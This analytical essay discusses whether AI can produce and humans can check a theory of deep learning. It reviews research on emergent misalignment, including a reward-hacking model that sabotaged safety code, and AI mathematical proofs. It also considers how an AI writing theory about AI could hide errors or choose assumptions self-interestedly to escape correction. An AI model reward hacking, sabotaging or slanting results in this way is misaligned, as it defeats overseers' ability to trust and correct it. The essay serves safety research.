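Nobody predicted the fourth case. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. On selected open-ended questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. Before publishing, the team showed a list of possible results to other researchers, who rated the real ones as highly surprising.

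In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on security. The model wrote the same code but did not become broadly misaligned. This suggested that the model was learning what sort of character would write the code, which in this case was a helpful teacher rather than a saboteur.

Later work supports this account. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity associated with toxic characters in the pretraining text. Strengthening it made models misaligned, and suppressing it reduced the misalignment. When they mixed bad examples into good training data, the pattern became more active before their behavioural test detected any misalignment. Monitoring the pattern could therefore give developers an early warning, although the researchers found it through interpretability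 and not from a theory of training.

Another explanation concerns why a model trained to behave badly in one area also behaves badly in others. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), trained models on harmful medical advice. They could confine the bad behaviour to medicine only by adding a penalty for changes in behaviour elsewhere. The general solution, behaving badly across areas, fitted the training data better for a given change in the weights, and the narrow models drifted towards it when the researchers removed the penalty. Singular learning theory would give a reason to look for such a difference, but no one used it to predict the result.

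The idea of a character did help researchers reduce misalignment in a new case. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training environments. It also became misaligned elsewhere, and in 12% of attempts it tried to sabotage code for a safety project. If this misalignment came from what cheating implied about the model's character, permission to cheat should prevent it. When the researchers added a line to the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75–90%. Anthropic said it had begun using this method, called inoculation prompting, in training Claude.

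A rough explanation found after the event led to a successful remedy within a year. The explanation is much less useful for predicting the size of an effect. Fine-tuning on insecure code made GPT-4o misaligned in about 20% of answers, but the same code had a much weaker effect on an open Qwen model. No one can yet calculate such a difference in advance, though frameworks such as Trait Selection Decomposition may eventually help.

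### Which alignment training carries over

Developers would also like good behaviour to spread from a narrow set of examples. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested several kinds of alignment training on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the choice. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why) and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

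Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not results on separate audits. A developer who looked only at the test would have thought the training worked. Overseers therefore have reason to check how closely the training data resembled the test before they trust a good score.

The results fit the idea that models generalise from the character their training data suggests, since advice, principles and stories all convey more about character than a list of correct choices does. But the researchers found what worked by trying it. A theory that could rank the datasets before training would be more useful, and the published results would be a good test of such a theory.

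| Case | Predicted or explained afterwards? | Did anyone act on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | Predicted loss in advance, but few specific behaviours | Developers plan training with them, and legislators set computation thresholds; no company has adopted a perplexity limit |
| Subliminal learning | Explained, with a condition that experiments largely confirmed | Unclear, because companies rarely disclose which models wrote their data |
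| Hallucination | Explained, with an error rate that researchers could still test | Partly: at least one prominent test now penalises wrong answers |
| Emergent misalignment | Explained, then used to find a remedy for a related case | Yes: Anthropic uses inoculation prompting |

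## Whether AI can produce the theory on its own

Most of the behaviour that overseers want to predict still has no theory, and AI systems may supply one. In the autumn of 2026, they solved mathematical problems that specialists had worked on for decades, sometimes with almost no help. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether they would need people to develop a theory of deep learning.

### Three proofs from November 2026

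The permanent of a matrix is calculated like its determinant, except that all the products are added, whereas the determinant subtracts some of them. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate determinants quickly, but nobody has found a fast method for permanents. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that none exists, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any fixed power of the matrix's width. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that many specialists saw this conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, as a step towards the more famous P ≠ NP, which remains open.

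Anthropic released a proof on 23 November, and OpenAI released another a few hours later. Anthropic's proof shows that the calculation needs at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations for some positive constant c. This bound equals n^(c(log n)^(1/3)), so it eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, though its exponent grows only as fast as the cube root of log n.

People contributed very little to this proof beyond the question and the existing mathematics. According to Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, an internal Claude model found the result, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of code for Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof. Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. The best-known human plan was geometric complexity theory, which mathematicians had developed partly for this problem,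 but Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Claude's proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry. It ends with diagonalisation, which Aaronson (2026) describes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* as a very old technique.

The second proof settles a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009 about polynomials whose inputs are bits and whose values stay between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the squared change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃, in which the fourth bit has an influence of 0.25 and no other bit has more than 0.02. Under the conjecture, if a polynomial of low degree varies appreciably, some bit has an appreciable influence, however many bits there are. An ordinary computer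 can then imitate a quantum one on most inputs by reading one influential bit after another. So quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer readings than ordinary computers need.

Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, ran its own research system on a non-public Anthropic model and had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day. People built the system and chose the problem, and the proof extends ideas from several mathematicians. The system then improved the result twice while working on related problems. Aaronson says in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he doesn't know how much PSI's system added to what the model could do by itself.

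People contributed most to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on it with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his letter, in which he says he was combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the matching situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". For example, Claude proposed how long a chain of certain transformations should be, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. His timeline of the main advances runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

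Most of OpenAI's own results needed less guidance than this. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who compares Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with the more than 370 results OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the network with the lowest total weight that connects a set of points. Aaronson reports that they credit the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, whose argument they then verified and simplified.

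### Anthropic's 26% estimate

Proving a given theorem is only part of research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

The increase is more informative than the level, because a constant rate of error by the raters can't explain it. If they had wrongly credited Claude with a tenth of all the work that people led, the figure for February would have been about 10%, not under 1%. But the raters might have overestimated Claude's role only in projects where it did a lot of the work, and that error would have grown as staff used Claude more. Research and development also includes a lot of engineering, so the figure doesn't show how often Claude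 chose what to study or had the central idea. The figure is good evidence that AI can carry out research projects at a leading company, but weaker evidence that it can develop a new science.

### AI results in learning theory

The clearest AI results in learning theory itself are smaller and date from 2025. In one, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave GPT-5 Pro a paper by Guy Barzilai, Ohad Shamir and Moslem Zamani on when the loss curve of gradient descent can flatten and then drop sharply. A developer who sees the curve flatten could stop training too early. For smooth convex functions, a simple class with no false minima, the three researchers proved that each step lowers the loss by no more than the one before if the learning rate is at most 1/L, where L is an upper bound on the curvature. They also found that this can fail at learning rates above 1.75/L.

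GPT-5 Pro extended the safe range to 1.5/L, a real improvement on the version of the paper it was given, and Bubeck checked the proof. But people had thought of the question, and the human researchers had already closed the gap by raising the bound to 1.75/L in a revised version of their paper.

The second result is more impressive. For some learning methods, adding an example can raise the expected error, contrary to what people usually assume. Marco Loog, Alexander Mey and Tom Viering had asked when this cannot happen. The question was open even for estimating the spread of a bell curve, one of the simplest learning problems.

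Suppose the curve has a mean of 0 and an unknown variance σ². The standard estimate, s², is the average of the squares of n observations. Its cost is the extra loss it causes when predicting new observations:

½(σ²/s² − 1 + ln(s²/σ²)).

This is zero when s² is exactly right. Averaged over all possible samples of at least three observations, the cost is

R(n) = 1/(n − 2) + ½(ψ(n/2) − ln(n/2)),

where ψ is a standard function called the digamma function. The average cost is 0.816 with three observations, 0.365 with four, 0.227 with five and 0.073 with ten. To show that it always falls, write m = n/2 and express the cost as an integral:

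2R = ∫₀^∞ (e^t − 1 + 1/t − 1/(e^t − 1)) e^(−mt) dt.

Since e^t − 1 is greater than t, the part in brackets is always positive. The factor e^(−mt) shrinks as m grows, so the integral shrinks too, and another observation always helps on average.

In December 2025 Mark Sellke and Steven Yin published a paper that covers this case and harder ones, including bell curves in many dimensions. Variants of GPT-5.2 Pro derived all the paper's results. Sellke and Yin asked the model to solve the problem and then to extend its answer, but they gave it no proof strategy or intermediate steps. They verified the proofs and wrote them up themselves.

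This is still a long way from a theory of deep learning. The learner in the example has one adjustable number, and the theorem assumes that the learner's model of the data has the right form. Theorists can't assume either about a large network. Neither result concerns how networks develop features or which of many possible functions they learn. OpenAI's model made a useful correction by finding a counterexample to the Alignment Research Center's conjecture about beating sampling, but people had defined the estimators and made the conjecture.

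| Result | Source of the question | Source of the main ideas | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| VP ≠ VNP, Anthropic's proof | Valiant | Claude | Lean |
| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | Aaronson and Ambainis | PSI's AI system, using earlier human work | Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann | Alpöge and Claude | Lean |
| Cheapest connecting network | Earlier computer scientists | GPT-6.2 Astra | The three human authors |
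| Step sizes | Barzilai and colleagues | GPT-5 Pro | Bubeck |
| Learning curves | Loog and colleagues | GPT-5.2 Pro | Sellke and Yin |

### Choosing the question

The main reason to doubt that AI can produce the theory alone is that people chose the question in all of these cases. Simon and colleagues expect deep learning theory to develop more like a science than a branch of mathematics. They want it to be comprehensive and intuitive, and to omit detail for the sake of insight. An AI system could prove many correct theorems about networks without meeting those standards.

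The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually clear target because experts had already vetted a formal statement of it in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's 17 million lines of code proved exactly that statement. No such statement exists for a theory of deep learning. Simon and colleagues can list what they want from such a theory, but a program can't check whether a theory is illuminating.

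In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where answers can be checked automatically, and on open-ended tasks. Developers can train models on verifiable tasks with a reliable reward. On open-ended tasks, they need a person or another model to judge the answers, and the model being trained can learn to impress the judge. Kapoor and colleagues still take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, so the gap suggests that progress will be uneven but doesn't prove that it will stop.

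Some of the autumn's results suggest that AI can do more than confirm human guesses. One concerns ω, the exponent that describes how the number of operations needed to multiply two n×n matrices grows with n. The school method takes about n³ operations, and Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969. In November, OpenAI used AI to prove that ω is exactly 9/4. Many experts had expected a different value, and Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that it was 2.

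Simon and colleagues would like to derive the exponent in a scaling law. Unlike ω, which has an exact definition and a single value, this exponent is measured and can depend on the data. A theorist has to decide which property of the data determines it before there is a statement to prove.

AI can invent new mathematical objects too. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. According to Aaronson (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had long worked on the conjecture, said that the proof contains "a completely new bizarre code". The code is conceptually new, but the model could judge it by whether it helped complete the proof. A new quantity in a science of networks has to be useful across many experiments, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

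AI has also changed the question in one small case. In August 2026 Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but raised the lower limit on the share of relevant points that obey it to 67.2%. According to Scientific American, it tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 other copies of Claude vet the approaches. Anthropic describes the result as an unintended by-product, and says Claude volunteered to write it up and recommended that a number theorist check it. Claude had recognised a publishable result that nobody had asked for, but mathematicians already tracked this percentage, so Claude didn't have to work out that it was worth measuring.

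### Cheap and repeatable experiments

Deep learning may be easier to automate than most sciences. A biologist might wait months for one experiment, while a theorist of deep learning can train a small network in minutes, change one setting and train it again. Simon and colleagues call such experiments "unusually easy to design, replicate, and interrogate". They wrote this to encourage human scientists, but it applies at least as well to an automated researcher, an AI agent that runs experiments with little human help.

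The two-layer linear network described earlier shows how this could work. If the starting weights make a₀ equal to 0.001, a pattern of strength 1 is half learned at time 3.45. An automated researcher might guess that learning time is inversely proportional to strength, which would predict a time of 34.5 for a pattern of strength 0.1. The measured time is 23.0, so the researcher would learn almost immediately that the guess is wrong. It could keep revising the formula and testing it on new strengths and starting weights until it found the correct one.

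New experiments also protect against formulas that fit by chance. Suppose the researcher tries 1,000 wrong formulas, each with a 1% chance of matching an experiment by accident. On average, ten will match the first experiment, and only 0.1 will also match a second, independent one. For human-run experiments in medicine or economics, the second test might cost as much as the first or be impossible.

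Mowshowitz quotes a similar argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky about the Riemann proof. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. If he is right, the numerical predictions in deep learning theory are on the verifiable side of the gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe, even though the theory as a whole is not.

Two difficulties remain even when experiments take little compute. A formula that works on small networks can fail on large ones, and a developer may have only a few large training runs a year to test it on. The harder difficulty is choosing what to predict. Saxe and colleagues solved the linear network by splitting it into modes. An automated researcher that recorded individual weights would have seen curves with no clear pattern, though it might have found the modes by searching for combinations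 of weights that behave simply. That search is plausible for a network with a known solution, but nobody knows whether a comparable simplification exists for a language model.

The results that are easiest to score are also not always the ones overseers need. A program can compare a predicted loss with a measured one to several decimal places, but there is no such measure of honesty yet. An automated researcher rewarded for accurate predictions would therefore probably make most of its early progress on quantities like loss and sharpness, which sceptics already consider the wrong quantities. People could prevent this by giving it better targets, but then it would not be producing the theory on its own.

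### AI in isolation

Simon and colleagues forecast that AI in isolation is unlikely to solve the theory suddenly, but events since April 2026 make that forecast look less reliable. Forecasts have underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In September 2025, Aaronson wrote that AI could help an expert get unstuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper (quoted in Willison, 2025). Fourteen months later, Claude wrote the paper on VP ≠ VNP. A week before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035, according to Yudkowsky.

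So the difficulty of the mathematics is no longer a convincing reason to think AI can't produce the theory. An AI system now has a good chance of settling a precise conjecture about networks with no further human ideas. Simon and colleagues list ten open problems, and any that theorists can turn into precise conjectures could be solved as suddenly as the problems in the October release were.

The forecast is stronger as a claim about the whole theory. The AI proofs drew on a large body of human mathematics. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen says that one OpenAI proof starts where his 2016 paper left off and gets past its limits with techniques that specialists in other fields probably already knew. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Deep learning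 theory is much younger, so AI would have fewer established results to combine. It could still borrow from statistics and physics, as human theorists do, but it would have to work out which borrowed ideas describe real networks.

A complete theory also can't come from a single proof, because it would need many results about different quantities, each confirmed by experiments at several scales. A rapid series of partial solutions is therefore more likely than a sudden, isolated one. But this doesn't support Simon and colleagues' further forecast that human scientists will make most of the breakthroughs. On well-defined problems, the evidence from late 2026 already suggests the opposite.

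### Without human ideas, or without human checking

"On its own" can mean that AI needs no human ideas or that it needs no human checking, and neither implies the other. The learning-curve paper contains no human proof ideas, but people verified it. The Riemann proof began with Alpöge's ideas, but proof checkers rather than human readers established that it was correct.

An AI should count as working without human ideas if nobody suggests the explanatory quantities, hypotheses or intermediate steps to it. It can still use the existing literature, since human scientists rely on that too. A suitable test could borrow its rules from First Proof, a project that sets research-level mathematics problems for AI. According to *DeepMind and OpenAI autonomously tackle First Proof*, the organisers planned to give each system one attempt with no human help, and to run companies' internal models in a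 computing environment that the organisers control.

For deep learning theory, the organisers could set aside several new datasets and network designs. An AI system would get the literature and a fixed budget for experiments, then submit a theory based on quantities it had chosen itself. It would have to use the theory to forecast scaling exponents, or the order in which skills appear, before anyone trained the reserved networks. If its forecasts were clearly better than those from fitted curves and the best human theories, the result would refute the view that AI needs human ideas to make this kind of progress. Overseers would learn more from a test that included a trait such as reward-seeking.

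The opposite view, that AI needs no human ideas, would be harder to refute because its defenders could blame any failure on the current model. Their case would be much weaker if new models kept proving conjectures that people gave them, but the models' own theories predicted no better than fitted curves.

Machines can already check formal proofs without people. The Lean and Mathlib communities report that two of the checkers used for the Riemann hypothesis came with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. But a proof in a science shows only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. A theorem about infinitely wide networks can be correct and still describe a real model badly. To check how well a theory describes real models, a program would have to compare the theory's predictions with training runs that its author did not choose.

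A single theory could refute the view that such automatic checks are enough if it passed all of them and then clearly failed on experiments that people designed independently. The view that people must check would look weak if human reviewers examined many theories and never found an error that the automatic checks had missed. Even if they found no such error in 100 theories, they could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% contain an error they would catch. This calculation also treats errors as random, whereas a model that acts to avoid correction could benefit from putting one where overseers rely on the theory.

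## Whether people can follow, check and use what AI discovers

Verifying a result, understanding it, and using it to oversee a system are separate abilities. For example, a program can verify every step in the derivation of the formula for learning times in the two-layer linear network described earlier. Someone who understands the derivation can say without calculating that the network learns weak patterns late. They also know that the slow start depends on the second layer, so they wouldn't apply the formula to a one-layer network. To use the formula in oversight, a person must also judge whether a real model resembles the simplified one closely enough, and then decide how long to keep testing.

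Kaiser, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences*, borrow a similar standard from the philosophy of science, under which a theory is intelligible if scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. They argue that an AI system could write such a theory even if people don't understand how the system works, just as physicists can explain their theories without explaining how their brains work. But a theory's author and readers need shared concepts, and the author has to explain any new concept using ones the readers already have.

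### What experts made of the autumn proofs

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the clearest case of people verifying a result without understanding it. Levent Alpöge released it as Lean code with no accompanying paper. Torres lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posed about such releases: whether the statement in Lean means what mathematicians have in mind, whether the code runs without errors, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof depends on a bug in Lean's core. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof within a day. None of the four questions is about why the theorem holds, and *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that Buzzard said "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

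The proof's length is a poor guide to how hard its ideas are. A written version runs to 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge first put it at more than 250,000, then admitted that this was a joke, and bets that most of the proof is unnecessary (Landymore, 2026). There may be a much shorter proof that nobody has yet tried to extract. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to take years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

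Experts got further with some of the other proofs. Four computer scientists at MIT and Stanford published an exposition of the Aaronson-Ambainis proof within days of PSI announcing it. They may have had a head start, since PSI had told Aaronson about the result several weeks before the announcement. Aaronson had not yet understood the proof of his own conjecture. A day after the two proofs of VP ≠ VNP were released, he could describe their shared outline, a compression step followed by diagonalisation, and explain how they avoid one well-known obstacle to such proofs, but not yet how they avoid another.

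Dana Moshkovitz had a harder time with the Unique Games proof, although it came with a written paper. In messages that Aaronson published the next day, she complained of irrelevant citations and unexplained steps, and said she couldn't read the paper without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's Astra model for the main properties of one component, it assembled them from claims scattered across the paper. At the time, almost nobody had understood any of the 372 results in that release. These reports show how slowly understanding follows verification, but they all date from the first few days, so people may still catch up.

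Some philosophers think a proof that people don't understand is hardly a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be shareable and intelligible, and should give people insight. This is partly a dispute about the word "proof", because mathematicians can now rely on the Riemann hypothesis whatever they call the code that establishes it. Aaronson (2026) makes a more practical argument for understanding in *The Mathocalypse*. He is sure that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas in OpenAI's papers once they understood them. Terence Tao, quoted by McBurnett, wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove a result and more for "proof digestion", the work of explaining a result and finding its best proof.

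Writing a formal proof can produce understanding. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) reports that in 2021 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked the Lean community to validate and clarify a complicated new proof. Scholze later said the project had taught him what made the argument work. But people wrote that formal proof piece by piece and discussed each piece with him, and readers of a finished file of 17 million lines don't get that experience.

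Understanding also protects against faults in the checker. Aaronson points out that past bugs in Lean's core allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining faults. He sees no sign that this has happened. By late November, several AI results had needed to be retracted, but none of them had a Lean certificate.

### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

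The best experimental evidence that people can learn new ideas from an AI system comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person.

Researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activity for concepts, in the form of directions that distinguished the plans it chose from those it rejected. They kept a concept only if it carried information missing from AlphaZero's representations of human games, and if examples of it could teach another AI system to choose better moves. For each remaining concept, they selected chess positions in which AlphaZero's move depended on it.

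Four grandmasters, all rated above 2600, then took part in three phases. They first solved four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. Next they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred sequence of moves but no explanation in words. Finally they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
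|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the grandmasters improved from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24. In one position, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a black pawn would advance to attack it, then moved the bishop back. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king and made a later queen sacrifice possible. One grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square, but called AlphaZero's version "clever" after seeing it. That grandmaster went from solving none of the four puzzles on that concept to solving two.

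The players did not fully grasp every concept. In puzzles about favouring space over captured pieces, one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but missed its subtler follow-up, then rejected AlphaZero's move in a later one. The players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suspect that the players were still relying on familiar strategies. An overseer could likewise understand an unfamiliar theory but fall back on old habits when making an important decision.

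The study is small, and the fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. The study also had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, and the puzzles varied in difficulty, so some of the improvement may not have come from learning the concepts. It is still decent evidence that experts can absorb some ideas from a system that can't put them into words.

Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), which summarises an excerpt from a book by Grace Huckins, adds that it is hard to judge how complete the players' understanding was. Science also has no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle, though deep learning might be an exception. A teacher could show people a dataset and a network design, ask which rule the network will learn, reveal the theory's prediction, then test them on new cases. The bracket networks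 described earlier would make good exercises. The correct answer would come from training the network, which is better than using AlphaZero to mark the answers, as the chess study did.

### Krenn's worry about physics

Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, expects computers to soon produce solutions that physicists can't understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable because he sees understanding things from first principles as the whole goal of physics. But he thinks tools, perhaps built on AI themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

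Krenn's own research suggests what the pieces might look like. In 2024 his group trained a language model to design quantum experiments by writing short, readable computer programs. Each program generates the designs for a whole family of experiments, so a physicist can see the pattern in the code and extend it to experiments larger than any in the training data. A theory of deep learning could take a similar form. For example, people would learn more from a ten-line program that predicts learning times for networks of any width than from a table of a million accurate predictions.

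Krenn and colleagues also proposed a test of understanding in 2022. A teacher, either a person or an AI system, explains a theory to a human student, and a human referee then questions both separately. If the referee can't distinguish the quality of their explanations in a range of situations, the teacher counts as having understood the theory. Overseers may care more about how well the student does, since that shows whether a person has learned the theory.

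These remedies work only if a solution has parts that make sense on their own, which nobody can guarantee for physics or for neural networks. A physicist who can't follow a solution can at least test it in a laboratory without wondering whether its author has a stake in the outcome.

### When AI writes the theory of AI

If an AI system writes a theory of AI, that theory could affect how people train, restrict or replace similar systems. The system may therefore have a stake in what the theory concludes, and it may also make mistakes. A proof checker offers only partial protection against bias or error, because it can't test whether the theory's assumptions hold for real networks.

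Suppose an AI system proves that reward-seeking will level off during a training run. As in the earlier toy model, the trait starts in 0.1% of attempts and its log-odds at first rise by 0.1 per step, but this rate decays exponentially as the model learns other skills. The theorem is correct for any speed of decay. A forecast requires a specific speed, and this one assumes a time constant of 40 steps when the true value is 80.

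| Time constant | Share at step 10 | Share at step 40 | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 steps (assumed) | 0.24% | 1.2% | 5% |
| 80 steps (true) | 0.26% | 2.3% | 75% |

Lean would accept both calculations. A careless author could have taken the wrong time constant from a small pilot run, and a self-interested one could have chosen it on purpose. Early data would not expose the error, because an overseer who inspected 10,000 attempts at step 10 would expect about 24 cases under one assumption and 26 under the other. By step 40 the expected counts are 124 and 228, which are easy to tell apart. An overseer who understands the theorem knows that the result depends on the time constant and would wait until step 40 to measure it, while one who knows only that the proof passed Lean has no reason to check it.

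### Errors that reviewers are likely to miss

An AI system could mislead people even if it had no stake in the answer. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argue this about plans to have AI agents do most alignment research in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They assume that the agents are not scheming, but still think the agents could produce a convincing safety assessment that is catastrophically wrong.

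Their argument turns on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Proving a theorem is a crisp task, because a checker can settle whether it is done. Deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much larger one is fuzzy. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI errors on such tasks may be harder to spot than human ones:

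- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- AI agents make mistakes that no person would think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under examination that it is in a test.
- Agents produce so much research that people have to review it in a hurry.
- Some arguments may depend on concepts that people can't follow.

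An experiment supports the point about approval. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models on human feedback and then asked people to judge the models' answers under time pressure. The training made the models more convincing without making them more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems.

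Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people combine results. Suppose an overseer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming, then reads ten papers whose findings are each twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same idea of how models generalise, and there is a 10% chance that this idea is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence either way. The probability is then about 5%, roughly 50 times higher, even though none of the papers contains a mistake in its own reasoning. Agents that share weights and training data are especially likely to share assumptions.

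Other sciences recover from shared mistakes through further experiments. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, and the idea was abandoned after experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity undermined it. Alignment researchers might not get that chance, because they could discover their mistake only when a model already in use turns out to be dangerous.

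This applies less to a theory of training than to a verdict on a particular model. Researchers can safely test the theory on small networks as often as they like, so much of the work has clear tests. It is harder to judge whether the results hold for a model too dangerous to experiment on. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) similarly limits its claims. It covers ten known failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, and warns that the findings may not carry over to open-ended research.

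Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents for the fuzzy tasks. People could improve their supervision, or train agents on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over to the fuzzy ones. The second approach requires a way to predict generalisation, and Bowkis and colleagues name learning theory as one possible source. This is a good argument for working on such a theory before AI does most of the research, because people would need a theory of generalisation to know whether to trust the agents that are supposed to supply it.

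### Registered predictions and independent replication

Several safeguards don't require reviewers to judge a theory by how convincing it looks. One is to have the theory's author register predictions before anyone runs the experiment. In the reward-seeking example, the AI system would have to publish its forecast of 1.2% at step 40, with a margin of error, and people would choose the training run. A result of 2.3% would count against the theory, and the AI system couldn't explain the difference away by adjusting the time constant afterwards.

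Registration is a weaker defence against an author that wants to deceive. A theory could be accurate on every network that people are likely to test but wrong about large models that operate without supervision. Reviewers therefore need to understand the theory well enough to work out its consequences themselves and devise tests that the author did not expect.

Replication helps only to the extent that the replicators make independent mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of errors will get past both. A second copy of the same model would tend to miss the same 10%. Models from different companies are better, but they still learn from much of the same text. People make different mistakes from models, which is a reason to keep some human replication even when AI reviewers are more accurate on average.

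Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring how well review works. One team would prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another would try to find them with AI help. Overseers could use the share of errors found to judge how much to trust a review that finds no errors, at least for errors like the planted ones.

### Training models to write checkable arguments

Developers can also train models to write arguments that are easier to check. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a strong model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much weaker model could verify. In some rounds they trained the strong model to write correct solutions that the weak model would accept, and in others to write wrong solutions that would fool it, while the weak model learned to tell them apart. As training went on, people working under time limits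 became better at judging solutions from the rounds that rewarded correct ones, although nobody had trained the model on human judgements. Training only for correct answers had made its solutions harder to check.

The model trained this way solved fewer problems than one trained only for correctness. People also became worse at judging the deliberately wrong solutions, so the same training taught the model both to write clearly and to deceive. The researchers also knew the right answer to every problem. For a theory of deep learning, they could reward correct numerical predictions, but they would have no known answer to whether an assumption is reasonable.

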